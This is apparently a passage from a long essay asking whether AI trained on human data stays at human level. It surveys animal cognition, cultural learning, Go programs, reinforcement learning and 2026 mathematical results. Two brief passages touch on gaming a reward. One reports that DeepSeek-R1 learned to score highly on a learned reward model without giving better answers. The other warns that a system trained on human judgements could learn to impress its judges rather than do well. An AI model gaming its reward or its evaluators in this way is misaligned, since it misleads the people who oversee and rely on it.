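Human ability might still be special if it differed in kind from other animals' abilities. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a reward under moving cups or choosing the right tool. Others were social, such as copying a solution that someone had demonstrated. On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees got about 68 percent right and the orangutans about 59 percent. On the social tests, the children scored about 74 percent, roughly twice as high as either kind of ape.

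The primatologist Frans de Waal and others objected that the testers were all human, which could easily have put the apes at a disadvantage in the social tests. The children were also far from fully grown, while many of the chimpanzees were adolescents or adults, so the study doesn't show that human adults reason about objects no better than chimpanzees do. It suggests that humans surpass chimpanzees at learning from others early in life, before they have any clear lead in dealing with objects.

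In the same year, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu had beaten university students at a memory task. Five numerals appeared at scattered places on a touchscreen, then white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and the students both got about 80 percent right. At 210 milliseconds, the students' score fell to about 40 percent, while Ayumu's hardly dropped.

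But Ayumu had practised far more than the students had. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns found in 2009 that people who practised could match his accuracy, and Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported a similar result the next year. Ayumu's performance is therefore poor evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than people, but better evidence that the human lead is uneven, since people needed training to match him on this task.

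General ability may not be uniquely human either. In 2017 Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence that animals have something like g, the factor that links people's scores on different mental tests. Mice that learn one task quickly tend to learn others quickly too, and in one study a common factor accounted for 38 percent of the variation across five learning tasks. Another study compared 62 primate species by how often scientists had reported tool use, innovation, social learning and similar behaviour, and a single factor accounted for about 65 percent of the differences. These factors could partly reflect something other than intelligence. A bold mouse may do well in every maze, and scientists may have watched some species more closely than others. If the reviewers are right, though, general ability varied in degree long before humans existed, which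 fits the view that the human level is a point on a continuum better than the view that it is a maximum.

### What one person owes to others

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that much of what looks like individual intelligence is knowledge that earlier people worked out and passed on. One of his examples is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people lived there successfully, partly on the spore cases of a fern called nardoo. The explorers copied them and ground nardoo into flour, but left out steps that make it safe to eat. They grew weaker even though they ate plenty of it, and both died. Their brains were as good as anyone's, but they couldn't work out in a few weeks what the Yandruwandha had learned over many generations.

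Whole groups can also lose knowledge. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Inuit in the far northwest of Greenland, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows. They went without both for about forty years, until other Inuit arrived and taught them how to make them.

People's reliance on inherited knowledge complicates any comparison between one machine and one person. An engineer who designs a bridge uses centuries of mathematics and other people's tests of steel, so her "human-level" performance depends partly on her culture. Human brains have probably changed little in the last 50,000 years, while what people can do with them has changed enormously. A skeptic like Chollet can fairly conclude that a slightly better brain would add little to what this accumulated knowledge already makes possible.

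But the same facts suggest that machines could gain a lot without becoming more intelligent. People have to teach each child from scratch, and a community can lose a skill when an epidemic kills those who have it, whereas a company can copy a program along with everything it has learned. If human power comes mainly from sharing knowledge, machines of human intelligence that were far better at sharing it could become much more capable than people.

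Culture also raises the standard a machine must meet to overpower humanity. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence compares a machine with the best individual humans. A machine could outperform each of them at nearly everything and still be unable to overpower eight billion people with libraries, factories and armies.

### The first species over the threshold

Bostrom argues that humans are probably the stupidest species that could have started a technological civilisation. Our ancestors' intelligence rose slowly, over millions of years. A species that became just clever enough to build a civilisation would start building one, and could get from farms to computers in a few thousand years. Evolution is too slow to improve a brain much in that time, so a species that has recently built a civilisation is probably only a little above the minimum intelligence needed.

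Evolution can be slow. According to Bostrom and colleagues, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent takes about 9,200 generations to spread from one in 10,000 of a population to half of it, or 230,000 years at 25 years per generation. People have farmed for only about 10,000 years, or 400 generations.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that civilisation starts soon after a species becomes capable of it. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, so people with roughly modern brains may have gone 290,000 years without farming. Perhaps farming first needed a stable climate, or enough shared knowledge to build on. If so, the threshold is partly cultural, and selection had more than 11,000 generations to raise human intelligence above the biological minimum. That is still a short time compared with the three million years or so in which brains in the human line roughly tripled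 in size. The argument therefore still supports a weaker conclusion, that humans are probably nearer to the least intelligence a civilisation needs than to the most that is possible, though they may not be exactly at that minimum.

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) questions whether general intelligence is much of an advantage. Horseshoe crabs have survived for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. When an asteroid wiped out the large dinosaurs and about 76 percent of all species, small animals that burrowed or lived in water and ate almost anything did best. Individual birds of large-brained species live longer, but large-brained mammals face a higher risk of extinction because they have long pregnancies, late weaning and small litters. Humans have also invented several ways to destroy themselves. Klotz concludes that the long-term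 survival value of general intelligence is unproven, and that even an AGI with the right goals might inherit the dangers of general intelligence.

Survival is a reasonable measure of evolutionary success, but whether human-level AI leads to superintelligence depends on what minds can do. Horseshoe crabs have survived for a long time but can't design computers, and an extremely capable species can be short-lived. The burdens of pregnancy and weaning also don't apply to machines. Klotz also calls intelligence the only biological strategy that threatens the species that has it, which is hard to judge from a single species. Cyanobacteria, one of the paper's examples of a lasting lineage, may be a counterexample, since they added oxygen to the air more than two billion years ago and some geologists think this helped freeze most of the planet.

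Klotz's evidence is more useful against the idea that human intelligence is close to the best possible. If selection has rarely favoured general intelligence, evolution has done relatively little to refine it.

### From the "village idiot" to Einstein

In 2008 Yudkowsky drew two scales of intelligence. The first, which he thought most people had in mind, puts a "village idiot" far from Einstein. His own scale puts the two almost together, with a chimpanzee and a mouse a little below them and a long empty stretch above. According to Brundage's *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Bostrom uses the same comparison in his book to show how far beyond Einstein a superintelligence might be. One reader at Overcoming Bias thought Yudkowsky had understated his point, since even a mouse has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, as Einstein did.

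People have used the scale to support two different claims. One is that intelligence could go far beyond Einstein's. The other is that AI will pass through the human range almost at once, because the human brains at either end of it are so alike.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) that the second claim doesn't follow. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, though some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. An inventor whose own car is almost as fast as the slowest of them might expect it to match the fastest soon. But the slow cars may be slow because they have broken fuel tanks. Each already contains nearly all the design work of a fast car and could be repaired in an afternoon, while the inventor might need two centuries to build a fast one. Similarly, many differences between people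 may come from small harmful mutations in a shared design. A dead brain can also closely resemble a living one, but that doesn't mean an AI at the level of a dead person will soon reach the level of a live one.

How wide the human range looks depends on the unit of measurement. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. It also mentions a mathematics competition in which a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. A commenter in *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* replies that on natural scales, such as running speed, nearly everyone falls within a factor of two or three. None of these figures measures how much work it takes to get an AI from one end of the human range to the other, which is the distance that matters here.

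Past systems give more direct evidence. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures progress in Elo ratings. A program reached a beginner's rating, about 800, in 1957. In 2006 one reached 2902, above the highest human rating ever, Magnus Carlsen's 2882. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) does the same for Go. The group's other histories include *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), about a fast-moving strategy video game, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), about sorting photographs into categories. The table gives the crossing times in years.

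| Task | First attempt to beginner | Beginner to top human level |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 | about 49 |
| Draughts | about 4 | about 38 |
| Go | under 19 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | about 0 | about 21 |
| ImageNet | over 14 | 3 |

For StarCraft the last column stops at a high professional level, and for ImageNet it runs from an untrained person to a trained one. If the scale measured the work that AI needs, the numbers should be large in the middle column and small in the last. ImageNet fits that pattern, but the four games show the opposite. Games may be unusual, since people can spend a lifetime getting better at chess but probably run out of things to learn about labelling photographs. An earlier page by Grace gave similar data on chess, Go and other fields. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) found that data very convincing and looked for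 a way to reconcile it with the common sense behind Yudkowsky's scale.

Chess programs kept improving at about the same rate after they passed the best humans. Their ratings rose by about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006, and by about 47 points a year from 2006 to July 2020, when the best program was rated 3558. A player with that rating could expect to take about 98 percent of the points against Carlsen at his peak. Ratings from pools of machines and pools of people aren't strictly comparable, so the small difference between the two rates means little. Steady progress past the human level is what one would expect if that level were an arbitrary point.

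More recent systems have crossed the range faster. In October 2021 OpenAI reported that its best system scored 55 percent on a set of school word problems, while a small group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60 percent. In July 2025 systems from two laboratories reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the Navier–Stokes solution followed in September 2026. In just under five years, AI went from below the level of a schoolchild to solving a problem that no mathematician had solved. AI improved similarly in programming contests. DeepMind's AlphaCode performed about as well as the median competitor in February 2022. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the main university contest, where the best human team solved eleven.

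In 2025 Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He added that it had taken less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. That is quick compared with chess, but slow compared with the days or weeks that some people in his circle once expected. It gives governments and laboratories time to notice the change, though perhaps not to do much about it. AI may also take longer to cross the human range in running a school or negotiating a treaty, where answers are harder to check than in mathematics and programming.

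### The way up

Hardly any of this evidence suggests that human intelligence is the highest possible. But we could know that greater intelligence is possible without knowing how to achieve it. In 2015 remarks that Brundage quotes, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio suggested that AI research might one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, which human intelligence may have hit too. This could explain why whales and elephants, whose brains are bigger than ours, aren't superintelligent.

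Chess illustrates how such a wall would work. A player usually has about 30 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead means examining about 30 times as many positions. A computer that is a million times faster could look only about four moves further, counting each player's moves separately, unless it found a way to ignore most of the possibilities. Real programs do ignore most of them, but their steady gain of 40-odd points a year also relied on computers becoming many thousands of times faster. If superintelligence required similar increases in computing power, AI could still far surpass people, but getting there would be slow and expensive.

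Chalmers also considers the worry that small improvements, starting from something like a human mind, would get stuck at a local maximum, a design that no small change improves. He replies that minds can vary in an enormous number of ways, so there are an enormous number of possible paths. Suppose each feature of a design has an even chance, independently of the others, of being one that no small change improves. A design with two features is then a local maximum one time in four, and a design with 20 features about one time in a million.

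That calculation applies to designs picked at random, and the human brain wasn't. Natural selection has had a very long time to make the easy improvements, so the remaining small changes are more likely to be harmful, as Hills and Hertwig argue. But selection was improving brains that had to run on scarce food and fit through a pelvis. Even if no small change would improve the brain under those constraints, some might without them. Most of today's AI systems aren't modified brains in any case, so engineers may be able to keep improving them even if evolution can't improve the brain any further.

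Chalmers adds that designers don't have to climb step by step. They can see a distant promising region and leap to it, which he calls "hill-leaping". The surgeon who removes an appendix does this on a small scale. Designers of Go programs may have done it too. The programs improved slowly for decades, and in 2015 the best were still no better than strong amateurs. Then engineers combined search with large neural networks, and within about two years a program had beaten the world's top-ranked player.

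The possibility of leaping to a new method is a strong reply to the claim that progress must stop at the human level. It is less helpful for predicting when progress will come, because somebody has to find the method first. In Go, that took people nearly fifty years. Chalmers allows that some regions may be out of reach of both climbing and leaping, though he expects the two together to go far beyond ordinary human ability.

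## Whether AI trained on human data keeps human limits

Perez also uses Go to argue that an AI made in the human image inherits human limits. DeepMind's first champion Go program began by learning from human games, and its successor trained without them and played better. Today's language models learn mostly from human writing, so if human examples hold a Go program back, they might hold these models back too.

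### How the Go programs learned

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described the original program, AlphaGo, which used two neural networks. One suggested moves, and learned first by predicting human experts' moves, then by playing games and becoming more likely to choose moves that had led to wins. The other estimated who would win from a given position, which it learned from games the program had played against itself. During a match, AlphaGo used both networks to search through possible continuations, spending most of its time on the promising ones.

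In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. No program had previously beaten a professional on a full-size board, and Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought this was at least a decade away. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

The 2017 program, AlphaGo Zero, was trained without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains that it was given little more than the rules and began by playing at random. Before each move, it used its network's predictions to search ahead, and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to predict more accurately both the moves found by searching and the winners of the games. The improved network made the next search better, which produced better moves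 to train on.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat the strongest earlier program, AlphaGo Master, 89–11. DeepMind later used a more general version of the method, AlphaZero, to master chess and shogi as well.

A side experiment supports Perez more directly. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves in a large collection of human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use and later preferred variations that the professionals had not known. So a program that only copies human players does seem to play worse as a result.

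But AlphaGo Master also started from human games. It used the same kind of network and the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero, and in January 2017 it beat the world's top professionals 60–0 online. The ratings below come from a tournament among the programs and use the Elo scale, as in chess.

| Program | Training | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
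| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | human games, then self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days (2017) | self-play only | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero's rating is 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee's, but 1,119 of those points separate AlphaGo Lee from AlphaGo Master, and both of those programs were first trained on human games. Much of that 1,119-point improvement came from better engineering. In a separate test, switching to a newer type of network added more than 600 points, and merging the two networks into one added about another 600. AlphaGo Zero is rated 327 points above AlphaGo Master, enough to win about 87 percent of games between them. Human games may not explain all of this gap, because AlphaGo Master also used some hand-made descriptions of the board that AlphaGo Zero did not.

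Dropping the human data therefore probably helped, but the program that started with that data was already far better than any human player. Perez's example shows that training shouldn't stop at imitation, but not that a system that begins with imitation will stay near the human level if it then gets another way to improve.

### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

Even pure imitation limits an AI less than one might expect. A perfect imitation of one mediocre chess player would play mediocre chess, but a language model learns from a great many people, who don't all make the same mistakes.

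Suppose that in some position 40 percent of players find the best move, and the rest divide evenly among three different blunders. A model that copied these proportions would find the best move 40 percent of the time, like the average player. But engineers can set a model's "temperature", a number $\tau$ that controls how strongly it favours likely options. If $p_i$ is the original chance of move $i$, the new chance is

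$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model finds the best move 40 percent of the time, as often as the players it learned from. At 0.5 it does so 57 percent of the time, and at 0.1, 99.7 percent. Lowering the temperature makes the model favor the players' most common move. If the other 60 percent of players all make the same mistake, that mistake is the most common move, and at 0.1 the model makes it 98 percent of the time.

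Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Transcendence* with small language models trained on the written moves of chess games from the website Lichess. Nobody told the models the rules or showed them a board, and each model trained only on games by players up to a certain rating. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500, well above any player in their training data.

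The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500. Zhang and colleagues think its data had too little variety, and they found that players' choices in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. Random mistakes may account for most of the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not between players rated 1500 and 2000. They also say that their results show a model removing errors, and give no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't. This was an early experiment, and 1500 is a modest rating, so it shows only that a model can outperform the players it learned from by a limited amount.

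Pooling what different people know can produce larger gains. Suppose ten doctors each know a different field perfectly and guess among four possible diagnoses for patients in the other nine. Each doctor is right 32.5 percent of the time overall. For a kidney patient, the kidney specialist gives the right answer and, on average, a quarter of the other doctors guess it, so the right answer gets 32.5 percent of the votes and each wrong answer gets 22.5 percent. A model that learns these proportions and always picks the most common answer will be right in all ten fields. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. As with the chess blunders, the result fails if the doctors who don't know the answer share a misconception instead of guessing at random.

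Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023 that predicting text can also be harder than writing it. Someone writing an arithmetic textbook can pick the prime numbers 83 and 97, multiply them, and print "8,051 = 83 × 97", but a model given "8,051 =" must find the factors to predict the rest. A chemist writes down the result of an experiment after seeing it, while the model has to predict the result without seeing it. Predicting human writing perfectly would therefore take abilities that no human writer has.

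No model predicts perfectly, though, and training may do little to teach the hard parts. Learning to factor large numbers would improve a model's predictions on only a tiny fraction of pages, while learning grammar and common facts can improve them more. The argument shows that the training goal doesn't stop at the human level, but not how far any particular model will get.

### Rewards for correct answers

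Since 2024, AI companies have added a training stage that resembles AlphaGo's self-play. It uses reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. For example, the model writes many attempts at a maths problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Correct attempts get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, and training makes the model more likely to write attempts like the correct ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the purest examples, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

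For each problem, R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts. Its training method compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the average $\bar{r}$ for that group of attempts and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, and each correct attempt gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, regardless of how the model reached its answers.

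At the start of training, the model solved 15.6 percent of problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. By the end it solved 77.9 percent, or 86.7 percent when the most common of 16 answers was used, well above the average human competitor. It also began to write much longer solutions, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this.

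Guo and colleagues had skipped the usual step of showing the model worked examples because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit it. Their later results give this some support. A more readable version, first trained on a few thousand examples written in a conversational, human style, scored only 59.0 percent on the same competition. They attribute the low score to the small number of examples. More reinforcement learning made up the loss, and the final model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 79.8 percent. As with AlphaGo Master, a human-like start did not prevent the model from improving later.

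Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from zero, R1-Zero began as a language model already trained on trillions of words from web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics. Guo and colleagues say this training enabled it to produce plausible attempts. A model that wrote letters at random would never get a competition problem right, so it would never earn a reward.

### New skills or better odds

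If a model has to find a correct answer by chance before training can reward it, perhaps training only makes it better at things it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model with a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will probably fail the first time, but it has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

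On one set of mathematics problems, reinforcement learning raised the share that a base model solved in a single attempt from 10.2 to 28.3 percent, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts from 69.1 to 63.9 percent. Of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues checked some of the base model's written solutions to the hardest problems and found that most of its successes were not lucky guesses. They conclude that training made the model better at using abilities it already had but less likely to try unusual approaches.

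Go may have been different because a player chooses among at most a few hundred moves, while a language model chooses each word or part of a word from a huge vocabulary, thousands of times in one solution. The model needs its training on human text to find anything sensible among so many possibilities, but that training also keeps it close to what people have written.

Later experiments have supported both sides, and a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the debate unresolved. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and found that the untrained model could solve every one within 64 attempts. It also found that longer training added a modest real gain in reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls the case for sharpening "decisive"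 based on 30 problems, but its main gain on the first attempt was 2.1 percentage points, which is less than one problem.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain the limit with the formula for R1-Zero's training. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every attempt gets a score of zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens on exactly the problems beyond the model's current ability. They addressed this by having a teacher model write solutions to 20 problems near that boundary in each round before returning to reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points above the base models' share, while ordinary reinforcement learning left it half a point below. However, the missing ideas came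 from a teacher, so this method doesn't explain how the most advanced model, which has no better teacher, could find new ones.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model without a teacher. They wanted puzzles whose solutions no model could have read, so they created a new programming language from a 2010 computer game about building factories that sort robots. The model failed all 128 attempts at one family of puzzles, and rewarding only perfect programs taught it nothing. Sun and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for each test a program passed until a few perfect programs appeared, then went back to rewarding only perfect ones. The model barely improved for about 450 training steps, then rather suddenly learned to solve the whole family.

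This is the clearest evidence here that reinforcement learning can teach a model something it couldn't do before. But the trained models still did badly on problems that needed an unfamiliar kind of solution, and Sun and colleagues think that the reward and the difficulty of the task determine whether training sharpens existing abilities or discovers new ones. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a similar limit. Models that had seen two-part problems learned to handle three to five parts, but models that had seen only single problems did not learn to combine them. In *KARL* (2026), which trained AI agents to find information, training improved results no matter how many attempts the agents had, which would not be expected if it only sharpened existing abilities.

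The difference between sharpening and discovery may also be smaller than it sounds. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can build new abilities by making simple steps reliable enough to chain together. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete all 20 about once in a million attempts, so in any realistic test it will seem unable to solve the problem. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95 percent, the model will succeed more than a third of the time. Most people would then say it had learned to solve the problem, even though it could already do each step some of the time.

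Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the limit they describe is set by the base model's ability, not by human ability. A base model that has combined what thousands of specialists know may, perhaps once in a thousand attempts, produce a solution that none of them would have found. Training that makes such solutions common would take the model beyond human ability, even though the base model could already produce them.

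### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think AI will have to rely much less on human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), they predicted that a new generation of AI agents would become superhuman by learning mainly from experience. Progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing", they wrote in a passage quoted by VentureBeat. They also expected experience to "ultimately dwarf" the amount of human data in use, as quoted in TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025). Experience, unlike the supply of human writing, gets better as models improve. A stronger chess player gets into more interesting positions, and an agent that runs its own experiments can choose harder ones as it learns.

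According to Physics World, Silver told a conference in Heidelberg that giving AI the knowledge people already have doesn't answer the deepest question, which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

This is an argument for expecting superhuman AI, but Sutton doesn't expect it soon. According to NUS News, he thinks that most reinforcement learning methods still can't learn continually and that superintelligent agents will take several decades. He also predicted that people would come to see language models as a "momentary fixation".

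That last prediction looks doubtful so far. The systems that have made the most progress since then still train on human writing first and then on experience, much as AlphaGo Master did. Silver and Sutton could still be right that experience will matter more and more, but AI has gone beyond human work without abandoning human data.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics gives the strongest evidence, because it has problems that many able people tried and failed to solve. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

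Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with the right spacing gives many such pairs. If a unit is 5 grid steps long, a point in the middle has 12 others at that distance, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². If a unit is √325 steps long, it has 24. Erdős conjectured, wrongly, that no arrangement could do much better than such grids as the number of points grew. Most mathematicians would presumably have agreed with him, so averaging out human errors can't explain this result.

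In July, Terence Tao wrote about another disproof in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The conjecture is about maps made from polynomials, such as the one that sends $(x, y)$ to $(x + y^2, y)$. Another polynomial map undoes it by sending $(u, v)$ to $(u - v^2, v)$. The conjecture says that a polynomial map can always be undone by another if its Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from its derivatives, is the same nonzero number everywhere. Someone using Anthropic's model Fable found a map in three dimensions that meets this condition but that no polynomial map can undo. Checking the counterexample takes little more than calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

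The Navier–Stokes problem shows more clearly how human and machine work fit together. The equations describe how a fluid moves:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu \Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each point, $p$ is the pressure, $\nu$ is how sticky the fluid is, and $f$ is any outside force. The term $(u \cdot \nabla)u$ appears because a moving fluid carries its own motion along with it, which can concentrate the motion in a small space. The term $\nu \Delta u$ is friction, which spreads the motion out. The problem is whether the motion can become so concentrated that the speed becomes infinite in a finite time.

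A much simpler equation shows how that could happen:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^2 - 2x + f$$

The $x^2$ term makes a large $x$ grow ever faster, and the $-2x$ term acts as friction. Without an outside force, an $x$ that starts at 1 shrinks towards zero, while one that starts at 3 becomes infinite in a little over half a unit of time. A smooth outside push can carry $x$ from 1 to 3, after which it becomes infinite without further pushing. In a real fluid, the same competition happens at every point in space at once, which is why the problem was so hard.

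In September OpenAI published a proof that the fluid equations can blow up in this way under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is about a hundred years of work if all of them worked the whole time. Software has checked the proof, so accepting it doesn't require trusting the agents that wrote it.

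No mathematician had managed this, but the agents started with a good deal of human work. Jean Leray had considered the possibility of a blow-up in 1934, and in 2014 Tao had proved that a modified version of the equations does blow up. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, a central idea came from people outside OpenAI, and the agents' achievement was to turn it into a complete proof in less than four days.

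In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the equations can blow up with no outside force, as Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). In the simple equation, this would mean finding a starting point above 2 instead of pushing $x$ there. They relied heavily on AI, but they were mathematicians and had chosen the problem themselves. The same month, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out.

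These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI trained on human writing can only do what people can do. But mathematicians can read the proofs, so the results don't show that the systems had ideas people couldn't understand. Doing a hundred years of work in 88 hours might also reflect speed and numbers more than greater insight. People posed all four problems, and although AI has now proved things that people hadn't managed to prove, it has so far done so mostly on questions that people thought worth asking.

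### Tasks without a quick check

Unlike most human work, Go and mathematics produce results that a computer can check. The rules of Go determine who has won, and a proof checker can check whether each step of a proof follows. AlphaGo Zero could therefore play about 19 games a second for three days and learn from every game.

An AI learning to run a school in the same way would have to wait at least a year to see how each attempt turned out. With a thousand schools to practise on, it would need 4,900 years to make as many attempts as AlphaGo Zero made in three days. People would also disagree about which schools had done well.

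Guo and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with DeepSeek-R1. No program can check whether an essay is good, so they trained another model to predict which of two answers was better and used its scores as the reward. When this training went on too long, the model learned to get high scores without giving better answers, so they used such rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. For tasks without a reliable check, they also used examples that people had written. They describe the general problem as unsolved.

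Perez's claim is most plausible where people have to write the examples or judge the results, because their limits may well carry over. But judging is often easier than doing. Someone who could never write a great novel may still recognise one, so a system that learned from such judgements could end up writing better than its judges. The danger is that it would learn to impress them rather than write well, and they would find it harder to tell the difference as it improved.

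Systems might also get around the problem by training on tasks whose answers can be checked quickly and carrying the skill over to other tasks. R1-Zero is a discouraging example, because it became very good at mathematics but its answers were hard to read, and it scored only 24.7 percent on a test of general helpfulness, compared with 87.6 percent for the final DeepSeek-R1. Style probably explains some of that gap, since R1-Zero sometimes mixed Chinese and English in the same answer. But Guo and colleagues found that more training on reasoning problems made a later version much better at mathematics and programming and only slightly better at giving the kinds of answers people prefer.

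## Whether intelligence is one ability or many

DeepSeek-R1-Zero became very good at mathematics while staying poor at general helpfulness, so one ability can improve much faster than others. This complicates the usual picture of an intelligence explosion, a curve of intelligence plotted against time. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that such a curve needs a single quantity on its vertical axis. If a mouse, a person and a machine can't be ranked on one scale, then "human level" isn't a point that a machine can reach and pass, and it is unclear what "far beyond human level" means.

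### The case against a ladder

In 2017 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, his essay on The Technium, compares the scale of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, which put fish below reptiles and people at the top. Every living species has evolved for equally long, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less intelligent in other ways. Kelly thinks of a mind as a bundle of many abilities, each with its own scale. He therefore expects AI to produce a variety of new kinds of mind that are "extra-human" rather than superhuman.

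Two minds can differ in many ways and still be comparable. An adult is better than a three-year-old at nearly every mental task, and so is more intelligent however we weight the tasks. The weights matter only when each mind is better at some important task. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence needs no weights because it requires a machine to far outperform humans in virtually every domain. "Smarter than humans" would therefore have a clear meaning for such a machine, even if there is no way to rank a squirrel against an octopus.

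Kelly also doubts that anyone will build such a machine. Like Goldfeder and colleagues, he expects a mind that does everything to do each thing worse than a specialist would. He notes that after 200 years of industry, machines as a class beat people at physical tasks, but no single machine beats an average person at all of them. Trade-offs like this are hard to avoid on a fixed budget, but with a larger one, engineers can often improve everything together. A new phone, for example, is better than a ten-year-old one at taking pictures, playing music and navigating. The industrial example also shows that a machine can displace people without beating them at everything, since power looms put hand weavers out of work.

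### Savants and strange intelligence

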